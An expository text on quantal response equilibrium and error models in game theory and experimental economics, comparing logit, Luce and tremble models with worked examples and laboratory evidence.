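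At these probabilities, Row's expected payoff is 2.82 from Up and 0.69 from Down. Playing Down therefore lowers Row's expected payoff by 2.13, and Row plays it 11 percent of the time. Playing Left lowers Column's expected payoff by only 0.79, and Column plays it 31 percent of the time.

### Why Row's behaviour changes

If Row's payoff of 9 were 1, both players would choose each action half the time in both the Nash and logit equilibria. Raising the payoff from 1 to 9 leaves Row's Nash probability at 0.5, because that probability has to keep Column indifferent and Column's payoffs have not changed. Only Column's Nash probability changes, from 0.5 to 0.1. Most people would expect Row's to change instead, since Row's payoff went up.

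In the logit equilibrium, both players change how they play. The higher payoff makes Row play Up more often, which gives Column a reason to play Right. Column's shift reduces the advantage of Up but can't eliminate it. If Column played Left only a tenth of the time, Row would be indifferent and go back to playing Up half the time, and then Column would have no reason to avoid Left. The equilibrium therefore lies in between, with Up still better for Row and Right still better for Column.

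This argument does not need the logit formula. Goeree and colleagues call a quantal response function regular if it satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every action has positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities are continuous and differentiable functions of expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
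- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

Monotonicity alone limits what can happen in the example. Suppose Row played Up no more than half the time. Then Up could not be better than Down, so y would be at most 0.1. But Left would be at least as good as Right for Column, so y would also be at least 0.5. These contradict each other, so in every regular QRE of this game x is above 0.5 and y is between 0.1 and 0.5, which is a fifth of all possible combinations of x and y. For a game with the same structure and slightly different payoffs, Goeree and colleagues prove that raising Row's payoff at Up/Left always makes Up more common and Left less common.

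Not all noise satisfies monotonicity. In another of their examples, three options have payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, and the noise has a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option then seems best about 26 percent of the time, and the middle one almost never does. (The paper puts the worst option's share at about a half, which would require much more noise.) *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) showed that QRE can fit any behaviour in any game if the noise is unrestricted. Most applications therefore assume that the noise terms are independent and identically distributed, which guarantees monotonicity.

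### Payoff differences or payoff ratios

An older rule, from Luce's work on individual choice, uses the ratio between payoffs:

P(a) = u(a)^k / Σ_b u(b)^k

The power k has the same role as λ. This rule follows from noise that multiplies payoffs, whereas the logit rule follows from noise that is added to them. The table gives the probability of choosing the better of two actions.

| Payoffs | Logit, λ = 1 | Luce, k = 1 |
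|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 67% |
| 101 and 102 | 73% | 50% |
| 100 and 200 | almost 100% | 67% |

Adding 100 to both payoffs has no effect on the logit probabilities, and multiplying both by 100 has no effect on the Luce probabilities. It is not obvious which property is more realistic. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) point out in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* that adding a constant to every payoff has no strategic consequences, so it is awkward that doing so changes behaviour under the Luce rule. The basic Luce rule also cannot handle negative payoffs. But a 25-cent error is unlikely when the stakes are a few pennies and common when they are hundreds of dollars. When Susan Laury and Charles Holt raised the stakes in an experiment from several dollars to several hundred, people's choices did not become less variable, and a rule based on ratios fitted the data better.

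The Luce rule has an exact solution in the Up/Down game. The odds of Up, x/(1 − x), are 9^(k/(1+k²)). When k = 1, the odds are 3, so Row plays Up with probability 0.75 and Column plays Left with probability 0.25. No other value of k makes Up more likely, so the Luce rule cannot produce the logit prediction of 0.89, although Row plays Up more than half the time under both rules.

### Mistakes or private payoffs

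The noise so far has represented mistakes. Players may get distracted, misperceive their payoffs or miscalculate. The same equations also describe players who make no mistakes and have private reasons for their choices, such as envy, spite, altruism or a dislike of risk. Each player knows their own ε, but the others know only its distribution. In this interpretation, the 11 percent of Row players who choose Down at λ = 1 have private reasons that outweigh the loss of 2.13.

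This second interpretation goes back to John Harsanyi, who in 1973 added small private variations to the payoffs of a game to explain why people would randomise. In the Nash equilibrium of the Up/Down game, Row is indifferent and has no reason to play Up exactly half the time. If Row players differ slightly in their private payoffs, each has a definite best choice, and Column faces a population in which about half choose Up. Harsanyi then let the variations shrink to zero, but McKelvey and Palfrey kept them, so a QRE with additive noise is also an exact equilibrium of a game in which players have private information about their payoffs. The Luce rule doesn't have this interpretation, because adding private variations to the stated payoffs cannot produce that rule.

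Data on how often people choose each action can't separate the two interpretations, but they predict different behavior when the same person faces the same situation again. If the noise consists of new mistakes every time, that person will sometimes choose differently. If it consists of stable preferences, each person will keep making the same choice and the variation will be between people. The interpretation also matters for judging outcomes, since a Row player who makes a mistake would have been better off choosing differently, while one who acts on a private reason would not.

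### What happens as the noise disappears

McKelvey and Palfrey proved that as λ goes to infinity, logit equilibria can only approach Nash equilibria. If one action remains worse than another by some fixed amount g, the odds of choosing it are exp(−λg), which goes to zero. In the Up/Down game, the route to the Nash equilibrium is roundabout:

| λ | Probability of Up | Probability of Left |
|---|---|---|
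| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Infinite | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Many games have several Nash equilibria, and the path can be used to select one. At λ = 0, the only logit equilibrium is for everyone to choose completely at random. McKelvey and Palfrey showed that in generic games, meaning all but exceptional ones, the path that starts there leads to a single Nash equilibrium. Other logit equilibria may exist at higher values of λ, but they lie on curves that do not connect to the starting point.

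Suppose two people each decide whether to join a project. Each gets 4 if both join, anyone who joins alone gets 0, and staying out always pays 3. Both joining and both staying out are Nash equilibria. Against someone who chooses at random, joining pays 2 on average and staying out pays 3, so as soon as λ rises above zero, both people stay out more than half the time. That makes joining even less attractive, and the path ends with both staying out, although both would be better off if they both joined. The selected equilibrium depends on which actions do well against very noisy opponents. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry* works out which equilibrium the path reaches in two-player coordination games with two actions each.

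### Why the limit need not be perfect or proper

The limit need not be a proper equilibrium, even though logit players make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff. In the contract game that Myerson used to criticize perfect equilibrium, logit does lead to the proper equilibrium. At λ = 0, each firm is as likely to sue as to sign, so ignoring the contract is slightly better than signing it. But suing lowers a firm's payoff so much that it soon becomes rare. By λ = 1, each firm signs 66 percent of the time and sues less than once in 10,000 times. As λ increases further, the probability of signing approaches one.

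But Hou, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* that the limit need not even be perfect. Van Damme and Weibull's example from the discussion of control costs shows why. Perfection requires player 1 to play top, because bottom is as good as top unless player 2 plays right by mistake. That mistake reduces player 2's payoff by 2, and player 1 also loses 2 if playing bottom.

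Under logit, player 2 plays right with probability r = 1/(1 + exp(2λ)). Bottom gives player 1 2r less than top on average, so the odds of top against bottom are exp(2λr). As λ grows, r shrinks exponentially, so λr goes to zero and the odds approach 1. In the limit, player 1 plays bottom half the time. Player 1 becomes more sensitive to payoffs, but the payoff difference shrinks faster than the sensitivity grows. Top is never more than 57 percent likely at any value of λ.

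Myerson's condition requires the ratio of a worse action's probability to a better action's probability to go to zero. The logit ratio is exp(−λ × payoff difference), which goes to zero only if λ times the payoff difference grows without limit. As λ increases, that happens whenever the difference stays above some positive number. The limit is therefore proper if all of each player's actions have different payoffs there. It can fail to be proper when two actions become equally good only in the limit. Such ties are common in payoff tables for sequential games, because plans that differ only at an unreached move have the same payoff.

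One remedy is to put trembles back in. Chen and Dang (2020), in *An extension of quantal response equilibrium and determination of perfect equilibrium*, apply the logit rule to a perturbed game and obtain a smooth path that leads to a perfect equilibrium. Hou and colleagues use a related version, in which players make logit responses as if everyone else also trembled. The size of the trembles, relative to their starting size, is

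1 / (1 + ln(1 + λ))

This goes to zero, but so slowly that λ times the tremble goes to infinity. At λ = 1,000, the trembles are about an eighth of their original size. In the example, suppose player 2's tremble to right starts at 1 percent. At λ = 1,000, player 1 then responds by playing top about 93 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent under ordinary logit, and the probability goes to one as λ rises further. The payoff-sensitive errors determine the path, and the trembles keep player 1 from becoming indifferent too quickly.

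### Estimating the precision

The theory does not specify λ, so researchers usually estimate it from data by maximum likelihood. For each value of λ, they compute the equilibrium probability P(a) of every action and then

L(λ) = Σ n(a) ln P(a)

where n(a) is the number of times people chose action a. The estimate is the λ with the highest L, the one that makes the observed choices most probable. Because every action has positive probability at any finite λ, no single odd choice can rule the model out.

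The calculation requires a new equilibrium for every λ. Bland and Turocy recommend starting at λ = 0 and following the curve of equilibria in small steps, checking the likelihood along the way. The likelihood can have more than one peak. In the Up/Down game, for instance, Row plays Up 86 percent of the time both at λ = 2 and at a λ between 0.5 and 1, and only Column's behaviour distinguishes the two.

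In games with many actions, such as auctions, computing the equilibria can take a long time. A popular shortcut uses the observed frequencies to calculate the expected payoff of each action, treats those payoffs as fixed, and finds the λ that best explains the choices. The two methods give the same answer in large samples if the players are in a logit equilibrium, but can give completely different answers if they aren't.

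Bland and Turocy demonstrate this with an experiment that Jack Ochs published in 1995, which used the game above with a payoff of 4 in place of 9. For periods 33 to 48, the full method gives λ = 3.31 and the shortcut gives 3.34. In the last four periods, Row played Up 45.5 percent of the time and Column played Left 28.5 percent. The full method estimates that λ is infinite, because the Nash equilibrium, with Up at 50 percent and Left at 20 percent, fits better than any noisier equilibrium. The shortcut estimates that λ is zero. Given the observed frequencies, Up was better for Row and Left was better for Column, yet both players chose their better action less than half the time, so their choices seem worse than random when treated as two separate decision problems. Bland and Turocy show that this can happen in this game however close the observed frequencies are to the Nash equilibrium.

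Estimates of λ are also hard to compare across experiments, because λ is measured in units of one over payoff. Converting payoffs from dollars to cents divides the estimate by 100 without changing the predicted behaviour. But if the stakes themselves rose a hundredfold and λ stayed the same, people would make far fewer errors.

### Deriving the precision from learning

Compte (2025), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, proposes a way to predict λ instead of estimating it. People learn through experience which actions are better, so their precision should rise over time, but only while other players' behaviour is stable enough to learn from. Learning stops if greater precision makes behaviour unstable.

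In Compte's model, players start at λ = 0 and repeatedly make logit responses to each other's most recent choice probabilities. If play settles, λ rises slightly and the process repeats. It ends at the highest λ that play can reach without becoming unstable. Stability depends on the matrix that describes how each player's response changes with the others' behaviour. Play is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than one in absolute value.

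For the Up/Down game, the test amounts to following a small disturbance from Column to Row and back. Suppose λ = 1 and Column plays Left one percentage point more often than in equilibrium. Row responds by playing Up about 0.95 points more often, and Column then plays Left about 0.41 points less often than in equilibrium. The disturbance has shrunk, so it dies out. At λ = 2, the same disturbance comes back as a change of 1.48 points, and play moves further and further from equilibrium. The boundary is at λ ≈ 1.66, where Row plays Up 88 percent of the time and Column plays Left 22 percent of the time.

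On this account, Row would keep playing Up far more than half the time, however experienced the players became. Compte shows more generally that precision has a finite limit in almost all games where every Nash equilibrium involves randomising. It also has one in some games that have an equilibrium without randomising. Where play stays stable at every level of precision, the model predicts that people learn to play a Nash equilibrium. The same person can therefore be precise in one game and imprecise in another, but researchers often estimate a single λ for a whole set of games. Multiplying all payoffs by ten divides the limiting λ by ten and leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

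The prediction has no free parameter for precision, but it depends on how quickly players adjust. Compte acknowledges that more gradual adjustment would make play more stable and bring the prediction closer to the Nash equilibrium. If players in the Up/Down game moved only halfway towards their new response each time, the limit would rise from 1.66 to about 2.75. Row would then play Up 81 percent of the time, and Column would play Left 15 percent.

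## Telling the two kinds of error apart in single decisions

In a game, one player's errors change what is best for everyone else, which makes it hard to tell what kind of errors people are making. A person who decides alone doesn't have to anticipate anyone else's errors. In that case, the noisy Nash model and uniform trembles make the same prediction. Quantal response, unlike both, predicts that people make an error less often the more it lowers their payoff.

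### A model with both kinds of error

People may make both kinds. Suppose someone chooses between two options, one of which is worth Δ more than the other, so Δ is the cost of an error. With probability ω the person's attention lapses and the choice is random. Otherwise the person follows the logit rule. The probability of an error is then

ω/2 + (1 − ω) / (1 + exp(λΔ))

The tremble rate ω appears as ω/2 because a random choice between two options is right half the time. The table uses ω = 0.04 and λ = 1.

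| Cost of the error, Δ | Trembles only | Logit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% | 37.8% | 38.2% |
| 1 | 2% | 26.9% | 27.8% |
| 2 | 2% | 11.9% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 2% | 0.005% | 2.0% |

Trembles hardly matter on close choices. Near Δ = 0, the error rate falls at (1 − ω)λ/4, or 24 percentage points per unit of Δ, compared with 25 without trembles. λ can therefore be inferred from how quickly errors fall as Δ rises from zero. When Δ is large, almost all the errors are trembles, and doubling the error rate gives ω.

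Leaving trembles out can distort the estimate of λ, because a few lapses on easy questions can make people look much less sensitive to payoffs than they are. If a researcher fitted the logit rule alone to the 2 percent error rate at Δ = 10, the estimate would be λ = 0.39, and the model would predict a 45 percent error rate at Δ = 0.5.

However, a choice can be obvious even when little is at stake. Almost nobody choosing between $10.00 and $10.01 would take the smaller amount, but with λ = 1 per dollar, the logit rule predicts that people do so nearly half the time, because it predicts near-random choice whenever the payoffs are close. To estimate ω from this model, researchers need choices where the better option is both obvious and much better.

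### Testing for a tremble

In *Testing for the presence of a tremble in economic experiments*, Moffatt and Peters (2001) studied how to test whether ω is zero when people choose between two options. They used the three classical statistical tests. The likelihood ratio test compares how well the model fits with and without trembles. The Wald test compares the estimate of ω with its margin of error. The Lagrange multiplier test fits only the model without trembles and checks whether adding a small tremble would improve the fit.

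Testing for a tremble is difficult because ω cannot be negative, so the value being tested, zero, lies at the edge of the permitted range. The likelihood ratio statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from adding the tremble, and researchers usually compare it with a chi-squared distribution. *A note on the asymptotic distribution of the Likelihood Ratio Test statistic* (2025) explains that this comparison assumes the true value lies strictly inside the range, and that real applications often violate this assumption.

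If people never tremble, a large sample will by chance be fitted best by a negative ω about half the time. Because ω cannot be negative, the estimate is then exactly zero, and so is the test statistic. The statistic follows the usual distribution only in the other half of samples, so the correct threshold for a 5 percent test is 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84. A researcher who used 3.84 would wrongly report a tremble only 2.5 percent of the time, but would miss more real ones.

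The Lagrange multiplier test keeps its standard distribution at the edge of the range, and it shows which choices matter most. If the logit rule gives an observed choice probability p, adding a small tremble changes the log-likelihood at a rate of

1/(2p) − 1

When Δ = 5 and λ = 1, a correct choice contributes −0.5 to the total and an error contributes +73.7, so one error offsets about 148 correct choices. Under the logit rule, about one such choice in 149 is an error, so the total should be close to zero. If errors are noticeably more frequent, the total becomes positive, which is evidence of a tremble. The full test also accounts for the researcher having estimated λ from the same data, since a lower λ would explain some of the extra errors.

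Moffatt and Peters also extended their method to panel data, in which each person makes many choices.

### Noise in choices between lotteries

Most of the evidence on errors in single decisions comes from choices between lotteries. When people face the same pair of lotteries twice within a short time, they commonly change their choice in 15 to 30 percent of cases. But the loss from an error is harder to measure here than in the examples above, because it depends on how much a person dislikes risk. Researchers therefore have to estimate preferences and errors together.

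Two studies from 1994 looked for the best theory of risky choice but made opposite assumptions about errors. Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, assumed that people choose the option they like less with a constant probability, which is a uniform tremble with an error rate of ω/2. They analysed 23 data sets with several thousand choices and found a short list of theories, from prospect theory to expected value, that fit well for their complexity. They suggested that the method could also compare refinements of Nash equilibrium, which likewise differ in the choices they permit. John Hey and Chris Orme instead added normally distributed noise to the difference in utility between the two lotteries, which amounts to quantal response with the probit rule.

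The assumption about errors can determine whether a theory appears to fail. Suppose people choose between $30 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $40, and later between a 25 percent chance of $30 and a 20 percent chance of $40. The second pair offers the same prizes at a quarter of the original probabilities. Expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability, implies that anyone who prefers the $30 option in one pair also prefers it in the other. In experiments, though, many people choose the certain $30 in the first pair and the $40 option in the second. Economists call this the common ratio effect.

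Suppose everyone prefers the $30 option but chooses it only 88 percent of the time in the sure-thing pair. If the error rate is constant, they also choose it 88 percent of the time in the long-shot pair. About 11 percent of people then switch from $30 to $40, and about 11 percent switch the other way. Cutting the chances to a quarter also cuts the difference in expected utility to a quarter, so under the logit rule people choose the $30 option only 62 percent of the time in the long-shot pair. In that case, 33 percent switch from $30 to $40 and only 7 percent switch the other way. A researcher who assumed constant errors would count this imbalance as evidence against expected utility, even though everyone's preferences fit the theory.

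If people also have different preferences, errors can even reverse the majority choice from one pair to the other. Suppose 60 percent of people choose the $30 option 90 percent of the time in the sure-thing pair, and the rest choose it 1 percent of the time. Under the logit rule, the overall share choosing $30 drops from 54 percent in the sure-thing pair to 48 percent in the long-shot pair, even though everyone's preferences fit the theory.

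*Decisions, Error and Heterogeneity* (Ballinger and Wilcox, 1997) used data on the common ratio effect to test six restrictions that researchers place on choice probabilities. The data supported two of them, one for aggregate data and one for individual data. But they did not support any of the assumptions about differences between people that give the aggregate model its power, or the versions for individual data that were specific enough to estimate. The usual simplifying assumptions about differences between people therefore seem to be wrong, which makes conclusions from pooled choices fragile.

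Wilcox (2008) compared five models of random choice in *Stochastic models for binary discrete choice under risk*, treating them as hypotheses to test in their own right. The comparisons suggest that the model of randomness may matter more than the theory of preferences when predicting what people will choose.

### Which error model fits better?

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared constant errors with noise on utility, using data from Hey and Orme's experiment. The 80 participants answered the same 100 questions in two sessions several days apart. At the end of each session, the experimenters picked one question at random and played out the person's preferred lottery for real money. Carbone and Hey combined each error model with nine theories of preference and fitted every combination separately to each person's answers from the first session, the second session,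 and both together, for a total of 4,320 fitted models.

With a constant error rate, how well a theory fits depends only on how many answers it gets wrong. If it gets 10 out of 100 wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 10 percent, whether those answers were on close questions or easy ones. With noise on utility, the theory fits much better if the 10 errors are on close questions than if they are on easy ones.

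Models with constant errors generally fitted better after a penalty for extra parameters, but people differed widely. For one person, eight of the nine best-fitting models, out of 18, had noise on utility. For two others, all nine had constant errors. Rankings this lopsided were much more common than chance would produce, and Carbone and Hey concluded that looking for one best error model for everybody would be seriously misleading. Their search procedure may not have found the best fit for the constant-error models, so it may have understated how well those models did.

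A constant error rate is hard to reconcile with how rarely people choose a clearly worse lottery. To make people change their answers 15 to 30 percent of the time, the rate would have to be between 8 and 18 percent. That rate should also apply to questions where one lottery dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given amount of money, and a better chance for some amounts. But Moffatt (2020), in *Experimetrics*, cites an experiment by Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden in which people chose the dominated lottery only about 1.5 percent of the time. Either people make fewer errors on easy questions, or some of the changed answers are not errors.

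Those few dominated choices are a problem for noise on utility as well. Moffatt points out that if the noise is small and the dominated lottery is much worse, only an "astronomically high" error could lead anyone to choose it. Adding a tremble solves this. If every dominated choice in Loomes and Sugden's experiment came from a random choice between the two lotteries, the tremble rate was about 3 percent.

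### Changing tastes and growing experience

People may also change their answers because their attitude to risk varies from moment to moment. In this random preference model, each choice is the best one for the person's current tastes. The model resembles the private-payoff interpretation of quantal response, except that the private reasons can change from question to question. It can explain a lot of inconsistency, but it can't explain dominated choices, because people prefer a better chance of more money whatever their attitude to risk. Dominated choices must come from something else, such as a tremble.

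An odd property of noise on utility partly motivates this model. Moffatt considers a choice between 2 for certain and an even chance of 1 or 3. Economists often measure dislike of risk with a coefficient that is zero for someone who cares only about the average payoff. With the usual utility function and λ = 10, someone with a coefficient of 2 takes the gamble 16 percent of the time. Someone with a coefficient of 20, who dislikes risk much more, takes it 43 percent of the time. This happens because the utility function becomes very flat at high coefficients, so the calculated difference between the options shrinks and noise has more influence on the choice. The utility lost through an error therefore depends partly on the formula the researcher chose, a difficulty that doesn't arise when an experiment pays people more for one option than for the other.

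Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, compared various combinations of random preferences, noise on utility and trembles. They used data from two samples of 46 people and paired the error models with expected utility and with rank-dependent theory, in which people can give some probabilities too much weight. They also allowed for changes in behaviour during the experiment. People distorted probabilities much less with practice, although they did not stop entirely, so their choices moved closer to expected utility.

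Trembles may fade too. Moffatt suggests that some random choices come from not understanding the task, which should happen mostly at the start. A simple formula for this is

ω = ω₀ exp(ω₁τ)

where τ is the position of the question in the sequence, ω₀ sets the initial tremble rate, and ω₁ is negative if trembles fade. If the rate starts at 10 percent and ω₁ is −0.02, it falls to 3.7 percent after 50 questions. Moffatt reports that this formula proved useful in Loomes and colleagues' study and in a later one of contributions to a public fund.

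Less frequent trembles and higher precision both reduce errors, but on different questions. In the example with ω = 0.04 and λ = 1, eliminating trembles would cut the error rate at Δ = 5 from 2.6 to 0.7 percent and leave the rate at Δ = 0.5 almost unchanged. Doubling λ instead would cut the rate at Δ = 0.5 from 38 to 28 percent, but the rate at Δ = 5 only to 2.0 percent. An overall decline in errors therefore doesn't show whether trembles became less frequent or precision rose.

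### Trembles in the study of repeated games

Researchers who study repeated games often use constant trembles so that one mistake does not rule out a strategy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting always gives a player a higher payoff in the current round, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Players may follow a strategy such as tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's previous move, or grim trigger, which cooperates until somebody defects and then defects forever. Each strategy prescribes a definite action in every round, so without errors a single departure would prove that a player was not following it.

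The strategy frequency estimation method, which Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced in 2011, therefore adds a tremble. Let m be the probability that a player does the opposite of what the strategy prescribes. If a player's choices match a strategy k times out of n, the strategy gives that record a probability of

(1 − m)^k × m^(n − k)

The researcher then fits a finite mixture model, estimating the tremble rate and the share of players using each strategy on a list. As Bland, Conte and Moffatt explain in *Experimental Data and Econometrics*, researchers using such models estimate from each person's choices how likely that person is to belong to each type, rather than assigning people to types in advance.

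The tremble rate determines how much each choice counts as evidence. Suppose tit-for-tat and grim trigger agree on all of a player's choices except one, made after the partner has defected once and gone back to cooperating. The player cooperates, as tit-for-tat prescribes. If m, the tremble rate assumed for every player, is 10 percent, that choice favours tit-for-tat by nine to one. But the odds should be 99 to one for a careful player who trembles only 1 percent of the time, and little better than two to one for a careless player who trembles 30 percent of the time. Giving everyone the same tremble rate therefore makes the evidence look too weak for careful players and too strong for careless ones.

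Bland (2020), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, extended the method to let tremble rates differ between people. Of 60 plausible versions, Bland selected one that used six strategies and allowed the distribution of trembles to vary by strategy. Trembles may vary this way because some strategies are harder to follow. Another possible reason is that the list omits some strategies people use. A player who followed one of those perfectly would seem to tremble often from the closest listed strategy.

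Even when tremble rates differ between people, they do not depend on how much payoff an error loses. Suppose someone generally plays tit-for-tat but often lets a defection pass when retaliating would gain almost nothing. Quantal response predicts that such lapses will be common because they lose so little. The strategy method weights them the same as errors that lose a great deal, so an analyst using it may conclude that the player trembles often or has a more forgiving strategy.

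## Simultaneous-move games: different predictions and laboratory tests

When people choose at the same time, each person's errors can change what is best for the others. Quantal response equilibrium then differs from Nash equilibrium in two ways. Players make errors less often when those errors lower their payoff more, and they anticipate each other's errors. Researchers can easily attribute a good fit to the first effect when it is mostly due to the second.

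### A price game with room for error

In *Learning and Noisy Equilibrium Behavior in an Experimental Study*, Capra, Goeree and colleagues (2002) tested logit equilibrium with a game in which two firms each name a price from 60 to 160 cents. The firm with the lower price sells one unit at that price. The firm with the higher price has to match it and, because of the delay, sells only α units. If the prices are equal, we assume that the firms split the total sales of 1 + α equally.

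A firm can always gain by slightly undercutting a rival that charges more than 60, so in the only Nash equilibrium both firms charge 60, whether α is 0.8 or 0.2. But the higher-priced firm sells 20% less than its rival when α is 0.8 and 80% less when α is 0.2, so most people would expect higher prices when α is 0.8.

Goeree and colleagues report an experiment that confirms this. Over ten rounds with changing opponents, the average price was 121 when α was 0.8 and 68 when it was 0.2. With a single error rate, the noisy Nash model predicts the same average in both treatments, so it can't explain the difference. Uniform trembles can explain at least part of the difference if players anticipate them.

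Suppose a firm expects its rival to charge 60 with probability 1 − ε and otherwise to pick any price at random. When α is 0.8 and the rival charges 60, matching it earns 0.9 × 60 = 54, and any higher price earns 0.8 × 60 = 48, a loss of 6. If the rival picks at random, the best price is about 133, which earns 92 on average, or 32 more than a price of 60. Charging 60 stops being a best response once 32ε exceeds 6(1 − ε), at a tremble rate of about 16 percent. When α is 0.2, the loss is 24 and the possible gain is only 7.5, so the tremble rate must reach about 76 percent.

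Above these rates, the firms can't both intend to charge the same price, because each would want to undercut the other. In a symmetric equilibrium they randomise over a range of prices that all earn the same. If F(p) is the probability that the rival charges less than p, and f(p) is its density, equal profit requires

f(p) / (1 − F(p)) = 1 / ((1 − α)p)

With α = 0.8 and a tremble rate of 16 percent, intended prices range from about 71 to 133, and the average price, including trembles, is about 88.

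The next table compares this with the other combinations of the two effects. The tremble rate is 16 percent, which reproduces the observed average for α = 0.2, and λ is 0.12 with payoffs in cents.

| | Average price, α = 0.8 | Average price, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 60 | 60 |
| Uniform errors that nobody anticipates (noisy Nash) | 68 | 68 |
| Uniform trembles that players anticipate | 88 | 68 |
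| Logit errors that nobody anticipates | 109 | 103 |
| Logit errors that players anticipate (QRE) | 128 | 78 |
| Observed | 121 | 68 |

Prices in the fourth row are high in both treatments and differ little because a firm that is sure its rival will charge 60 loses the same amount at every price from 61 to 160. When that loss is 6, each of these hundred prices is about half as likely as 60 under logit, so the firm charges more than 60 about 98 percent of the time. When the loss is 24, it still does so 85 percent of the time.

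So anticipation produces most of the difference between the treatments, under both logit and uniform trembles. When α is 0.8, a firm that expects high prices from its rival can raise its own price at little risk, which makes high prices even safer for the rival. When α is 0.2, a spread of prices above 60 makes undercutting attractive, which pulls the average price down.

The level of prices is better evidence that the likelihood of an error depends on how much payoff it loses. When α is 0.8, no rate of uniform trembles raises the average price in the symmetric equilibrium above about 111, well below the observed 121. The logit predictions of 128 and 78 are both too high, but they were not fitted to these data. The value of λ came from an earlier experiment with a different game and the same subject pool. Some subjects may also have hoped for tacit cooperation, which none of these models includes.

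### Predictions that depend on the cost of errors

A cleaner test needs a prediction that anticipation alone can't produce, such as how often people make each of the possible errors in the same decision. In the contract game with the option to sue, logit firms at λ = 1 ignore the contract far more often than they sue, whereas firms that meant to sign and trembled uniformly would do both equally often. The test requires at least three actions, so it can't be run in the two-action games that many experiments use.

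Trembles and quantal response can also differ in how they predict play will change with the stakes. Multiplying every payoff by four changes nobody's best response, so uniform trembles predict the same play as before, whether or not players anticipate them. Under logit, it is equivalent to multiplying λ by four. In the Up/Down game where Row gets 9 at Up/Left, if λ is 0.5, this reduces Column's probability of playing Left from 42 to 19 percent, the same as raising λ to 2. This prediction assumes that λ stays fixed, and it doesn't hold for every form of quantal response. Under the Luce rule, the stakes make no difference.

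Changing a player's own payoffs provides a further test. In the Up/Down game, raising Row's payoff leaves Row's Nash probability at one half but makes Up more common in every regular QRE. Small uniform trembles do not have this effect, even if players anticipate them. Row's total probability of Up, including accidents, must still be one half to keep Column indifferent, so Row offsets the accidents by slightly adjusting how often Row intends to play Up. Column does the same to keep Left at 10 percent.

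This stops working when players choose at random more than 20 percent of the time. Column then plays Left by accident more than 10 percent of the time, so Up becomes strictly better for Row, and Row's probability of playing Up jumps from 50 to about 90 percent. If the payoff at Up/Left is 4 instead of 9, the jump occurs at a tremble rate of 40 percent. Anticipated trembles can produce an own-payoff effect only if they are frequent, and the effect is then abrupt, whereas quantal response predicts a gradual effect at any level of noise.

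The number of players can also separate the models. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone in a group of N people gets V if at least one of them volunteers, and each volunteer pays C. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, each person is indifferent, which requires C = V(1 − p)^(N−1), where p is the probability of volunteering. The probability that nobody volunteers is therefore

(1 − p)^N = (C/V)^(N/(N−1))

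The equilibrium probability that nobody volunteers increases with group size, N. With V = 0.8 and C = 0.2, it rises from 12.5 percent in groups of 3 to 22 percent in groups of 12. But in an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, groups without a volunteer became steadily less common as group size increased from 3 to 12.

Accidental volunteers would explain this, since a large group usually has at least one. But uniform trembles would have to be very frequent, because people offset them, as before, until the trembles alone supply more volunteers than the Nash equilibrium requires. For groups of six to fail less often than groups of three, people would have to choose at random at least 59 percent of the time. A logit equilibrium with λ of about 11, close to the value used for Goeree and colleagues' graph of the game, has failure rates of 12.5, 11, 9 and 7 percent for groups of 3, 6, 9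 and 12. Volunteering unnecessarily reduces a player's payoff only slightly here, so logit players do it often without being equally prone to larger mistakes.

### The contest between logit and noisy Nash

The Up/Down game is a version of matching pennies, in which one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. In Jack Ochs's 1995 experiments, 16 subjects played each version for 56 to 64 rounds, with Row's payoff at Up/Left equal to 1, 4 or 9. Row players chose Up more often when this payoff was higher, contrary to the Nash prediction. But Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, found that logit overpredicts the effect.

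McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior*, tested own-payoff effects and stakes together in four such games. Row's payoff at Up/Left was 90 in one game and 40 in another, and every other winning payoff in those two games was 10. They also varied the size of the payoffs while keeping the Nash equilibrium the same. In eight sessions of 12 subjects, each subject played 50 rounds of each game they faced, producing 4,800 pairs of choices.

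Logit predicted four effects of payoff size, but none was statistically significant. In three of the four games, the noisy Nash model had a higher log-likelihood than QRE, even though it wrongly fixes Row's probability of Up at one half.

The noisy Nash model can fit the data better than logit even when its prediction for Row is wrong. Suppose that, in the game with a payoff of 9, Row plays Up 65 percent of the time and Column plays Left 25 percent of the time. With an error rate of 37.5 percent, noisy Nash matches Column exactly but misses Row by 15 points. Logit has only λ to fit both players. At the λ that puts Left at 25 percent, it predicts that Row plays Up 89 percent of the time, which is 24 points too high. A higher λ improves the prediction for Row but worsens the one for Column. The best compromise, at λ of about 5, has an average log-likelihood of −1.283 per pair of choices, compared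 with −1.256 for noisy Nash. Over 1,200 pairs, the total log-likelihoods differ by more than 30 points, which is decisive by the usual standards.

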